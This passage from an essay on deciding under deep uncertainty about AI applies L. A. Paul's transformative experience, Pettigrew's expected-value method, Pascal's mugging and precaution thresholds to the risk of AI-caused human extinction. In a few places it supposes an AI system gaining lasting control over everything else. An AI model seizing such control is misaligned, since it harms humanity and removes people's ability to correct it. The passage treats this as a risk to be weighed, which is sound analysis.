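The usual way to choose between two options is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results for each option. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that this method fails when someone can't know what an outcome would be like. One of her examples is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say that it is marvellous and that no human could understand it. Someone who wants to decide by what a vampire's life would be like for her can't assign that life a value. Becoming a vampire would also change what she cares about, so even if she would be glad afterwards, it isn't clear whether she should decide by her present preferences or her later ones. Paul thinks that having a child is a choice of this kind.

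Some of Paul's critics answer that people can rely on evidence from others. A woman who has never had a child can ask parents, or read studies of how happy they are. Paul replies that an average may not apply to this woman, and that if she relies on the average to decide, she is no longer choosing from her own point of view.

Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, treats the value itself as uncertain. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that parenthood would be worth 10 to her and a 40 per cent chance that it would be worth −5. Its expected value is then

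0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4,

and she can compare that with staying childless. She doesn't have to imagine being a parent, but she does need some idea of the range of values and how likely each is. That is usually possible for parenthood, because there are so many parents.

Nobody has come back from an aftermath to describe it, so the range of values is largely guesswork. A person could still do Pettigrew's calculation, but the figures would come from their general views about the future.

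Often, though, the value of an outcome doesn't depend on what it is like to experience it. Paul accepts, for example, that people can sensibly avoid being eaten by a shark without knowing what it is like. Someone can likewise judge that human extinction would be terrible, or that an end to hunger would be good, without picturing the world in which it happens. It is much harder to judge how good a world would be if people had merged with machines and no longer wanted the things they want now.

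Bad aftermaths may therefore be easier to evaluate than good ones, much as Cowen thinks they are easier to describe. Because their value is clearer, people may give them more attention than their probability justifies.

### Pascal's mugging

Once people can put a value on extinction, they may be tempted to let that value decide the matter, however unlikely extinction is. In a 2009 dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet anyway, and promises to use magic powers to reward him enormously the next day. Pascal hardly believes him, but the mugger keeps raising the reward until it outweighs the doubt, and Pascal hands over the wallet. Yudkowsky had named the problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. The historical Pascal had argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it worth living as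 a believer.

Suppose the wallet is worth one day of happy life, and the mugger promises a million days. If Pascal gives him a one in a billion chance of telling the truth, the offer is worth a thousandth of a day and he should keep the wallet. At the same odds, a promise of a trillion days is worth a thousand days, so he should hand the wallet over. Pascal can keep the wallet however large the promise if his probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows. It may well fall that fast, since the mugger can promise more without being any more able to deliver it.

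Philosophers have suggested other ways out, such as a limit on how valuable anything can be, or ignoring all very small probabilities. The second needs care because small risks can add up. If each of a man's 50,000 car journeys carries a one in ten million risk of death, his total risk is about 0.5 per cent. But if he considered each journey separately and ignored any risk below one in a million, he would never wear a seat belt.

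Infinite stakes make the calculation useless. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity, so a plan with a 40 per cent chance of saving the world scores the same as one with a one in a billion chance. Very large finite stakes cause a similar problem when the direction of the effect is in doubt, as Good thought it was for his machine. If an action has about a one in a billion chance of saving 10^20 future lives and about the same chance of destroying them, a tiny change to either guess can reverse the result.

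Most people who worry about AI aren't in Pascal's position. At Alexander's 33 per cent, the danger to people alive today is reason enough for concern, even without counting future generations. However, a decision about whether to act should depend on how much the action changes the risk. A researcher who lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves, on average, eight of today's eight billion people. Her one-in-a-billion estimate deserves attention if she can explain how her work would reduce the risk, but not if she chose it because anything smaller would have made the work look pointless.

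### Decisions that need a picture of the aftermath

Many decisions don't require a detailed forecast. A homeowner can install a smoke alarm without knowing how a fire will start or what life would be like after it. One of Mowshowitz's readers pointed out that engineers can tell that a reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to society over the next century.

Ngo argued that anyone who finds the danger from AI credible should make investigating it a priority, whether they put it at 10 per cent or 90. This is plausible because research takes few resources compared with what is at stake. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 units and a precaution would halve its probability. If the precaution causes a loss of 1 unit, it is worth taking whenever the probability of disaster is above 0.2 per cent, and almost everyone in the debate could agree on it. If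 it causes a loss of 200 units, the probability has to be above 40 per cent. A long halt to AI development could cause a large loss, since it might delay cures for diseases, so people who support or oppose one have to argue about how probable disaster is.

The much earlier *Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (Cowen, 2006) defended judging actions by their consequences even though nobody can foresee the distant ones. If a doctor can save a thousand people from a disease, she should do it, although one of their descendants might become a tyrant. A descendant might equally prevent a tyranny, so the unknown effects give her no reason to hold back. This reasoning works less well for a decision to cross Vinge's threshold, because the distant effects are most of what people are deciding about.

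Being able to intervene also reduces the need for prediction. One of Ngo's readers gave the example of pinball. Nobody can predict the ball's path after a number of bounces, but a skilled player can keep the game going by predicting a few bounces at a time. Cowen's suggestion that people will learn to make AI safe as they see more of it depends on this kind of control, which works as long as people notice mistakes in time and can still correct them.

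Being able to picture the aftermath matters most for irreversible choices, such as giving one system lasting control over everything else or fixing the goals it will pursue. Mowshowitz said he wouldn't board a plane with only a 90 per cent chance of landing safely, and that if everyone had to fly eventually, he would work on the plane first. Cowen answers that the passengers are already leaving the ground. How long people can safely wait depends on what rival companies and governments would do in the meantime, which forecasters can study without imagining anything past the threshold.
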